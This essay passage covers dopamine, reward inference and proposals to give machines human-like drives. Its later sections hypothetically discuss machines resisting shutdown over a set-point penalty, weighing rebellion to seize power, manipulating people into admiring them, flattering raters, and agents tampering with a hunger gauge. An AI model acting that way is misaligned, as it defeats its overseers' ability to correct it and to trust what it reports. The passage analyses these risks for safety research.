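In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues, from the same laboratory, varied the time between a reward and the next tone and counted the trials before mice began to lick in anticipation.

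| Wait between trials | Trials needed | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

When the wait was ten times longer, the mice needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so the total time was roughly the same. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute waits and 3.6 with ten-minute waits. The theory of looking back from rewards predicts this relationship, whereas standard temporal-difference models treat the learning rate in such a simple task as a free parameter and don't predict it.

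Other laboratories defend forward prediction. Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards to weaken their link between a cue and a reward. Extra rewards without a cue weakened the link more than extra rewards with their own cue, which the researchers took as evidence that animals predict forwards. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may treat the two cues as similar. If so, every reward still follows a familiar cue, and the link should survive for longer. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated dopamine fibres in place of natural rewards to examine how the brain might carry out each step of the temporal difference calculation. They think the brain's wiring carries out these steps.

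The prediction error describes many recordings well, particularly in simple tasks with regular trials. It is less reliable when rewards arrive at irregular times, as they usually do outside a laboratory. An engineer who applied the standard formula to the mice that received random drops would conclude that sugar water became more rewarding with experience, even though those mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

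### Solving for the reward

If dopamine does carry the prediction error, recordings of it might reveal the reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest this as a way to estimate an animal's reward function without the heavier machinery of inferring it from behaviour. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

so anyone who knows the error and both values can calculate the reward. Mineault and colleagues warn that signals differ between dopamine neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. There is also a mathematical problem that perfect recordings would not solve, because the values are unknown too.

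Choose any number *P*(*s*) for each state, with zero for the end of the trial. Add *γP*(*s′*) − *P*(*s*) to the reward for each step, and subtract *P*(*s*) from each value. The new error is

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta' &= \big[r + \gamma P(s') - P(s)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s') - P(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - P(s)\big] \\
&= r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \delta
\end{aligned}$$

Every *P* cancels, so the two sets of rewards and values produce exactly the same errors. In the monkey example, let *P*(B) be 0.5 and *P* be zero elsewhere:

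| | Original account | Altered account |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Reward from B to the end | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Starting value of B | 0 | −0.5 |
| Error from A to B | 0 | 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0 |
| Error from B to the end | 1 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |

A perfect recording of *δ* is consistent with both accounts. In the first, the monkey values only the juice. In the second, it also values reaching the waiting period, but starts with a low estimate of the value of what will follow.

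More trials don't help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the monkey corrects each value by a fifth of the error. After one trial, *V*(B) rises from 0 to 0.2 in the first account and from −0.5 to −0.3 in the second. On the next trial, the errors are 0.18 and 0.8 in both accounts. The two values of *V*(B) always stay 0.5 apart as they rise.

For a single path like this one, the recordings can't distinguish the two rewards from any other pair, because a suitable *P* can turn one pair into the other. Recordings are more informative when there is a choice of paths. If B had two exits, both ending the trial, *P*(B) would change both rewards by the same amount. If the errors were then 1 for the left exit and 0.2 for the right, the left reward would have to be 0.8 larger, whatever *P* was.

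### When the difference matters, and how to resolve it

The altered reward doesn't change what the agent should do, because over a whole trial the added terms cancel except for the value of *P* at the start, which is the same for every route. From A, the discounted total is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original reward and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 with the altered one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding terms of this form never changes the best policy.

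The inferred reward becomes a problem if an engineer uses it in a new environment. Suppose A and B are rooms, the exit from B is locked, and A has a side door leading to a reward of 0.3. A robot using the original reward would take the side door, but one using the altered reward would enter B for 0.45 and get stuck.

This is consistent with the proof, because the full altered reward also includes a penalty of 0.05 for every step spent waiting in B, and those penalties would eventually cancel the 0.45. But the monkey never waited in B with the exit locked, so no recording includes these penalties, and the engineer would probably assume that waiting has no penalty.

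Researchers could resolve the ambiguity if they knew the starting values. If B is a picture the monkey has never seen, its value should be zero, which rules out the second account. But this is only an assumption, and Schultz and colleagues note that new stimuli excite dopamine neurons for the first few presentations. Researchers would also need the learning rate to track how the values change from there, and Burke and colleagues found that this rate could differ tenfold between schedules.

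Measuring the reward signal before it reaches the dopamine neurons would be more direct. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, these neurons receive information about reward and about changes in predicted value, and add the two. Recording the reward input separately would give *r* without knowing *V*. Mineault and colleagues recommend mapping the connections into dopamine regions, which could help find such inputs.

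Experimenters could also end an early trial as soon as the monkey reached B. If the monkey understood that nothing more was coming, the error would be 0 in the first account and 0.45 in the second. This is probably the most practical of the three, but experimenters would have to repeat it for each state whose reward is in doubt.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an agent's recorded behaviour optimal, or at least likely. It does not require dopamine recordings. Ng and Russell introduced an influential version in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for machines.

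Ng and Russell also recognised that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward function of zeros explains anything an animal does. To choose among the solutions, they preferred reward functions that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but an animal may only slightly prefer what it does to the alternatives.

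Newer methods usually assume that better actions are more likely, without being certain:

$$\text{probability of action } a \propto e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *λ* is how consistently the agent picks the better option. If a mouse turns left 73% of the time and right 27%, *λ* times the difference in value must be about 1. The difference could be 1 with a *λ* of 1, or 0.1 with a *λ* of 10, so these choices alone don't determine how much more the mouse values turning left.

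Combining dopamine recordings with behavioural data doesn't remove the ambiguity in the monkey example. Subtracting *P*(*s*) lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so neither the choice probabilities nor the prediction errors change.

Watching an agent in several environments can help infer its reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in what the same actions lead to, the inferred reward will work in a new environment, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine that reward.

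*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) identifies a deeper difficulty. Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Three explanations make identical predictions about a mouse that always turns left: it might want what is on the left and plan well, want to avoid the left and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and turn left out of habit.

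Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to infer what they want. A true account has to describe both the person's wants and all their biases. An account in which the person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake, is about as simple, or simpler. Choosing between the two accounts requires assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and those can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

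Mineault and colleagues hope that inferring rewards from brain recordings as well as behaviour would make the results less ambiguous and less dependent on the assumption of rationality. A dopamine burst when the mouse finds food on the left would favour the first explanation over the other two, but only given a theory of what dopamine signals. Most studies so far have inferred rewards from behaviour first and compared them with neural activity afterwards.

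### Worms, mice and simulated agents

Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Worms remember the temperature at which they grew up with food. The researchers tracked them on a surface that was warmer at one end, and inferred how much the worms valued each combination of temperature and rate of change in temperature. Well-fed worms headed towards the remembered temperature and also moved along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms moved away from the remembered temperature, and their behaviour depended on the temperature but not on how fast it was changing.

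A fixed reward function suits a short recording of a worm better than a long recording of a mouse, because the mouse may drink until it is no longer thirsty. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) therefore describes the reward as a weighted sum of a few reward maps of a labyrinth, with weights that can change over time. For thirsty mice, one of the inferred maps gave a high reward to the water port. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards that change over time, but its method can calculate them exactly only when behaviour divides into a limited set of states.

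Kwon and colleagues (2020) accounted for mistakes with inverse rational control. They assume that an animal acts rationally given its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and they infer its beliefs and rewards together. In simulations, the method recovered the beliefs and rewards that the researchers had given the agents. This check is necessary, but the agents were rational by design. If a real animal isn't, its irrationality will appear in the results as odd beliefs or rewards.

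*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to animals that forage together. Such an animal may move towards food because it wants it or because it expects a companion to leave some. The method inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, and these depended on both location and the other animal. It assumes that each animal's expectations match what its companions do, so it could infer a preference when an animal has only misjudged a companion. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the inferred rewards fit the behaviour, not that they are the true rewards.

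### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

A few projects also use brain recordings. *NeuRL* (2022) first infers a subject's rewards from behaviour, then fits a map from recorded spikes to those rewards so that it can decode rewards from new recordings. Because the map is fitted to the inferred rewards, it is also fitted to any errors in them.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from behaviour alone and used neural data to test them. Mice explored an open arena without any reward from the experimenters, and a program divided their behaviour into ten types of action, such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues inferred a reward for each transition from one action to the next, then compared these rewards with dopamine recorded in the dorsolateral striatum while the mice explored. The average inferred reward correlated with average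 dopamine at about 0.3, so it explained about 9% of the variance.

A correlation above zero is encouraging, since the method used only behavioural data. The method also infers how much each reward varies, and that variation had a similar shape to the dopamine fluctuations. But Wu and colleagues chose a lopsided reward distribution because dopamine signals were known to be lopsided, so they built in part of the resemblance.

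The comparison also treats dopamine as the reward, whereas the standard theory treats it as the prediction error. The two are equal only when the predicted values cancel out. Earlier work on the same recordings gives some support for treating dopamine as the reward, because a simulated agent that received it as reward reproduced the mice's behaviour. A better test would also calculate the prediction errors that the inferred rewards imply and compare those with dopamine. If the errors matched dopamine no better than the rewards did, that would count against either the inferred rewards or the theory.

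### Songbirds

Nobody knows what goal a mouse has when it explores an empty arena, but researchers can hear the goal of a young male zebra finch, which is to copy an adult tutor's song. As *Correctness is its own reward* describes, he memorises the song early in life, then practises alone until he can reproduce it. He isn't fed for singing well, so something in his brain must compare what he hears himself sing with what he remembers, and turn the result into a signal that improves the next attempt.

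Dopamine neurons carry such a signal. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played a distorting sound over one syllable of a bird's song in about half of its renditions. Dopamine neurons that project to Area X, a region needed for song learning, fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, they fired more at the moment the distortion could have occurred. The bird's own singing thus produced the same pattern of dopamine responses that better- and worse-than-expected juice rewards produce in monkeys. Unlike the EEG signals used to train robots, this signal comes from the learner itself.

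*Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* studied Bengalese finches, which normally adjust their song when experimenters alter what they hear. Depleting dopamine impaired this correction even though the task involved no external reward. It also changed the sound of the song. The researchers suggest that dopamine may affect effort and the choice of correction as well as signalling errors.

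Researchers have also traced much of the circuit. According to Mineault and colleagues, cortical areas involved in memorising the tutor's song compute the evaluation, and dopamine neurons pass it to the basal ganglia, where reinforcement learning takes place. *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* reports that the dopamine regions also connect directly to HVC and RA, two other parts of the song system.

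This makes the reward much easier to identify than in the monkey example. Experimenters can record the tutor's song, which gives them an independent idea of what the bird is aiming for. They can make any syllable worse on demand, which helps distinguish between competing reward functions. They can also record from the areas that send the evaluation to the dopamine neurons.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may compute other learned rewards, such as money or aesthetic preferences, in a similar way: the cortex recognises something, and older circuits treat it as good or bad. If so, recovering a person's reward function would mean recovering what their cortex has learned to recognise, as well as any innate drives. Unlike the finch's song, which lasts about a second and is learned from one tutor, a person's standards come from many people over many years, and there is no original recording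 to check them against.

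## Whether machines should be given the brain's drives

Suppose neuroscientists resolved the ambiguities of inferring rewards from dopamine and behaviour, and wrote down a person's whole innate reward function. It would probably include terms for food, warmth, company and revenge. An engineer could copy all of it into a machine, install an edited version, or use it only to help a machine understand people.

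### Mammalian values as a starting point

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) mainly propose using knowledge of the brain's drives to help machines understand people. They imagine a household robot that cooks the family's cat because cats are nutritious. The robot hasn't been told what the cat means to the family, and nobody could list every such fact in advance. Some safety researchers therefore want machines to learn what people value by watching them, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Sarma and Hay agree, but point out that a learner has to start with some assumptions.

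"Mammalian Value Systems", by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, divides human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, it uses seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced mostly to evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine would start with these and learn the rest from people's behaviour, books and films.

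A robot with better starting assumptions needs fewer observations. Suppose the family strokes the cat every day, and this is three times as likely if the cat is a companion as if it is food. The robot needs five days to become 99% sure that the cat is a companion if it starts from even odds, but only three if it starts from odds of nine to one in favor of companion. This advantage matters less than it did in 2016, because language models have since learned from text how families feel about their pets.

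Sarma and Hay also go much further, describing a desirable machine as mammalian values merged with AI cognition. A robot can use knowledge of rage to predict when people will be angry, but it could be dangerous if rage were one of its own motives. They cite Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, and fear is largely a desire for self-protection. The seven systems are therefore more useful as a description of people than as a design for machines. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), suggests much the same use, in which the decomposition gives AI systems a better first guess about human values.

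### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, wants to give machines an edited set of human drives. He divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and learns from experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules set by the genes and supplies innate reactions and rewards.

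In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to the subject, Byrnes asks why a human cortex learns human skills and a squirrel cortex learns squirrel skills if both learn in roughly the same way. His simplified answer is that the human brainstem rewards high social status, while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn.

Genes can't specify which neurons will represent "a scientist I admire", because those neurons acquire their meaning through experience. Yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of such a scientist, so an innate reaction must be able to respond to a learned idea. Byrnes proposes that circuits called thought assessors connect the two, each learning to predict a particular innate reaction from whatever the person is thinking. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learns to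 predict this laughter could later respond to a joke, which combines danger and safety in a more abstract form.

### Evidence for and against the division

Adam Marblestone supports this account in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk. In 2016, he helped propose that the brain has many cost functions. He now argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, and he thinks these signals are where neuroscience has the most left to teach them.

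Marblestone cites several findings:

- A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Detailed innate rules would need specialised parts, while a general learner would not.
- Two laboratories identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control the search for company after isolation and the start of mating.
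- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This suggests many separate training signals instead of a single reward.

He also counts songbirds as evidence, because their dopamine neurons respond to a comparison with a song the bird has memorised.

The variety of cell types is the weakest of these findings. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, which could require many kinds of cell even if neither region helped train the cortex. The mouse circuits are better evidence that social drives have an innate basis, but they don't show how a human brain connects such a drive to an idea like "colleague".

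Marblestone accepts that the division isn't absolute, since the steering regions change somewhat with experience and the cortex has some structure from the start. Many evolutionary psychologists believe that genes build much more specific knowledge into the brain than Byrnes allows. People may also need fewer social drives than he thinks. Rewards for food and warmth could teach an infant that people matter, because it depends on others for both.

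Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, and expects that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. The broad claim that old regions beneath the cortex provide innate training signals is well supported. But Byrnes's plan for machines depends on the thought assessors and the social circuits, which are both still hypotheses.

### An edited set of social drives

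In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two ways engineers might give a brain-like machine good motives. They could set its desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law. Or they could design its reward function, using human social instincts as a model, and let its desires develop from that. He has worked mostly on the second.

He sketched how these instincts might work in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 post that he has since turned into a preprint (2026). In July 2026, Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, asked what would happen if engineers installed them. He concentrates on four rewards:

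| What the reward depends on | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding |
| How the other person feels about you | Approval: being liked is rewarding | Provocation: angering them is rewarding |

Byrnes would keep the two drives on the left and leave out the two on the right, by making the machine treat everyone as a friend. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But a machine with no capacity for spite might misread spiteful people, because in his account sympathy works partly by briefly simulating what another person feels. He suggests that the machine might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

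Sympathy alone would also be dangerous, because a powerful machine that wanted only to maximise pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that the approval reward would prevent this. He argues that in people this reward leads to pride in honesty and in respecting what others want, and that most people wouldn't drug their friends against their will.

Installing the drives would take three steps. Engineers would first find and label the concepts of human emotions that the machine had learned. Next, they would make sure it used those concepts whenever it attended to a person. Finally, they would connect the concepts to its reward while people talked to it and reacted to its answers.

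The version Byrnes likes best adds a dislike of being confused. Someone who loves wine often comes to admire wine experts, and then takes pride in becoming one. Byrnes thinks a machine that enjoyed understanding things might likewise come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. It would then study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He is unsure how enjoyment turns into pride in people, and says he expects the plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less.

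All of this is meant for a future machine that learns continually through reinforcement, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. Marblestone notes that if large language models are enough to reach general intelligence, the theory will have little relevance to AI safety.

### Rewards with a set point

Hunger is much easier to write as a formula than sympathy. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between the state of its body and an ideal state, the set point. The reward for eating is the amount by which this distance falls. With a single need and squared distance, a simplified version of their formula is

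$$r = (h^* - h)^2 - (h^* - h - k)^2$$

where *h* is the current level, *h\** is the set point and *k* is the intake. For a set point of 10 and an intake of 3:

| Starting level | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth three times as much to a very hungry animal as to a slightly hungry one, and it is a punishment to one that is full. The formula also makes the animal cautious. For an animal at level 4, a guaranteed 3 units gives a reward of 27, while a coin toss between nothing and 6 units gives an average reward of 18.

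The value of a meal or a drink can depend on an animal's other needs. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance between the animal's current state and its ideal state, with one dimension for food and one for water. If the animal is short of only 3 units of water, drinking them reduces the drive from 3 to 0, a gain of 3. If it is also short of 4 units of food, the same drink reduces the drive only from 5 to 4, a gain of 1.

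An animal with this reward should try to stay near its set point for as long as possible. To see why, let *D* be the distance before a step and *D′* the distance after it, and split the reward into two parts:

$$D - D' = \big[D - \gamma D'\big] - (1-\gamma)D'$$

With *P* = −*D*, the part in brackets has the same form as the terms that Ng, Harada and Russell proved can't change the best policy. The remaining term is a penalty at each step, proportional to the distance from the set point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is a tenth of the distance. With no discounting it disappears, and an animal that starved for a month and then recovered would receive as much total reward as one that had been well fed throughout. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also note the connection to such terms in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

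Simulated agents with this reward behave sensibly in simple settings. Animals that repeatedly receive alcohol after a signal learn to raise their body temperature in advance, which offsets the alcohol's cooling effect. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and had no information about which states were dangerous. Over a million trials, it never moved more than 40 units from the set point.

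### Whether having enough prevents harm

A machine rewarded for each paper clip it makes always gains by making more. A set point of ten clips penalizes an eleventh, but the machine still gains by making sure it keeps its ten. If it has a 1% chance of losing them all, its expected squared distance from the set point is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and it can reduce this by guarding the clips, storing spare materials or stopping anyone who might interfere.

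In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) show how self-protection can interfere with helping. One simulated agent controlled the food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner with no other supply. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step. An agent driven only to keep its own energy high almost never shared, even when its energy was high, because passing the food, unlike eating it, risked letting that energy drop.

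Letting this agent observe its partner's hunger did not lead it to share food. It began to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own. Eating when hungry then lowered its total drive by 2.94, and feeding a hungry partner lowered it by 1.47. An agent that could also see the partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

They found the same pattern in two environments where agents could move around and where eating too much took an agent away from its set point. Having enough food therefore didn't make the agents generous. The result also supports Byrnes's view that a machine can understand people's feelings well without caring about them. It is weaker evidence of kindness, because the experimenters wrote the partner's welfare into the reward.

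Caution that stops a machine from gambling might also stop it from trying to seize power. A reader commenting on Byrnes's July post cites a report on risk-averse AI by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, and argues that such a machine would prefer a small, certain payment to a risky rebellion. Byrnes replies with a case where a rival AI is about to destroy everything, including the cautious machine. If rebelling gives the machine a 50% chance of stopping the rival, it will cooperate only if advising humans gives it a better chance. The reader thinks it would settle for an easy way to reduce the danger. They disagree mainly about how safe the machine would judge cooperation to be, which a set point doesn't determine.

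What a set point regulates also matters. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from a machine's task reward whenever its internal state leaves a healthy range. This could help keep a robot from running down its battery. But if the penalty also applied to being switched off, the robot would have an incentive to resist its operators, contrary to Russell's principle. Set points for things outside the machine, such as the temperature of a building, avoid this particular problem. A set point generally limits how much of something a machine pursues, but not the actions it will take to maintain that amount.

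### Harm by people who have these drives

Human drives haven't prevented wars, fraud or cruelty. Byrnes's first reply is to leave out the worst drives. He also argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well. This is reasonable, but it shows only that some human-like disposition would work, and people's dispositions differ enormously. He accepts this, and next hopes to study how differences in the strength of innate drives produce different personalities. Nobody yet understands this well enough to choose how strong each drive should be in a machine.

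The problem is worse if the machine is far more capable than its operators, because many people behave well partly for fear of being caught, and such a machine might not have that fear. Byrnes responds from his own experience that he feels uneasy about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them, so he thinks his honesty comes from pride rather than fear. He concludes that such motives can persist despite a great imbalance of power, but only if the reward function produces them in the right way. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since no human has ever had as much power as the machine he imagines.

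### Upbringing and culture

Two people with the same drives can grow up to feel ashamed of different things. A reward function specifies how a learner reacts to its experience, so copying one doesn't determine what the learner will come to value.

Sarma and Hay expect a machine to pick up the cultural part later. Children learn their society's customs about food without living through the history that produced them, and a machine could learn customs in a similar way from books and films. But books and films also contain plenty of cruelty and prejudice. Whether the machine admired the hero or the villain would depend on its drives and on how people responded to it.

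Byrnes points out that engineers could choose whose approval the machine cares about, whereas parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire. This choice would make the machine's upbringing more predictable. It would also give a great deal of influence to whoever made it, and no one can determine from knowledge of the brain who that should be.

### A different body and childhood

Byrnes thinks human social drives rely on innate cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. In a machine, the same cues might miss some people or match things that aren't people. The machine could become indifferent to human suffering, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

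In Yoshida and Man's later experiments, an agent learned how its own hunger affected its outward expression, then reversed this relationship to estimate its partner's hunger from the partner's expression. The method depended on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. A machine without a face or a stomach can't use itself as a model of a person like this. It would have to learn about human feelings from people, perhaps through video and conversation, and engineers would need to check whether it had learned correctly.

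Children are also weak and learn slowly, which gives adults years to correct them. A machine might learn much faster and gain far more power before anyone noticed something had gone wrong.

### Exploiting the reward

Animals will work for saccharin although it contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain this as a mistake in estimating the reward. The brain judges food by taste before digestion, and sweetness makes saccharin seem nourishing. Any drive that relies on an estimate can go wrong in this way, including a drive to make people happy.

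The approval reward is especially easy to exploit. Byrnes expects a machine to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across. A very capable machine might even manipulate people into admiring it. This weakness is the main reason he prefers to start from a dislike of confusion.

If engineers keep correcting the circuits that tell the machine what is good, their labels will sometimes be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the machine may learn to seek out those situations. If they stop, the machine's concepts will continue to change and the old labels will gradually lose their meaning. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing, which is roughly what happens in human life. This problem is a more serious objection than spite or rage, because it would apply even to a perfectly chosen set of drives.

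### Goals that suit a machine

Evolution shaped drives that helped animals survive and reproduce, and there is little reason to want a machine to do either. Marblestone therefore wants to learn how the brain teaches itself, without copying the brain exactly. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a superintelligence.

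The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton points to maternal instinct as a case in which a baby strongly influences a much more capable adult. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's suggestion into a research programme, though still a speculative one. Care for someone weaker is closer to what people want from a powerful machine than status-seeking or fear. But mothers constantly overrule their babies, and adults would probably object to a machine that did the same to them.

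### Human feedback and written principles

Developers of language models mostly specify good behaviour without drives. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. In another, a model checks answers against a list of written principles.

Both are more direct than installing drives, because they start from what people say they want. If a written principle turns out badly, anyone can read it and propose a better one. It would be much harder to work out which term in a reward function had caused a bad habit after years of learning. Brain recordings haven't provided a shortcut so far, since fine-tuning on fMRI data from people judging moral stories produced no measurable benefit.

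Byrnes objects to feedback on the grounds that a machine that wants approval now will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval will try to control what they think. He also doesn't know how to turn a complicated written description into the goal of a brain-like machine. This is less of a problem for language models, which have already learned a lot about what words mean. But a model that follows its principles during training may still depart from them in a new situation.

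Drives might help most when nobody is watching. Raters can reward only what they can judge, whereas people with a strong approval drive can feel proud or ashamed even when alone. If engineers could reproduce this, a machine might behave well without constant supervision. But Byrnes's plan includes people who talk to the machine and react to its answers, so drives would add to human feedback rather than replace it.

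Researchers could compare the three approaches on a small scale by extending the food-sharing experiment. They would reward one agent when an observer sees it share, another when a program judges that it followed a written rule about sharing, and a third when its partner's measured hunger falls. After training, they would remove the observer, change how the partner expresses hunger, and let all three agents tamper with the hunger gauge. The third agent might keep feeding its partner without the observer, but it would have the strongest reason to tamper with the gauge.
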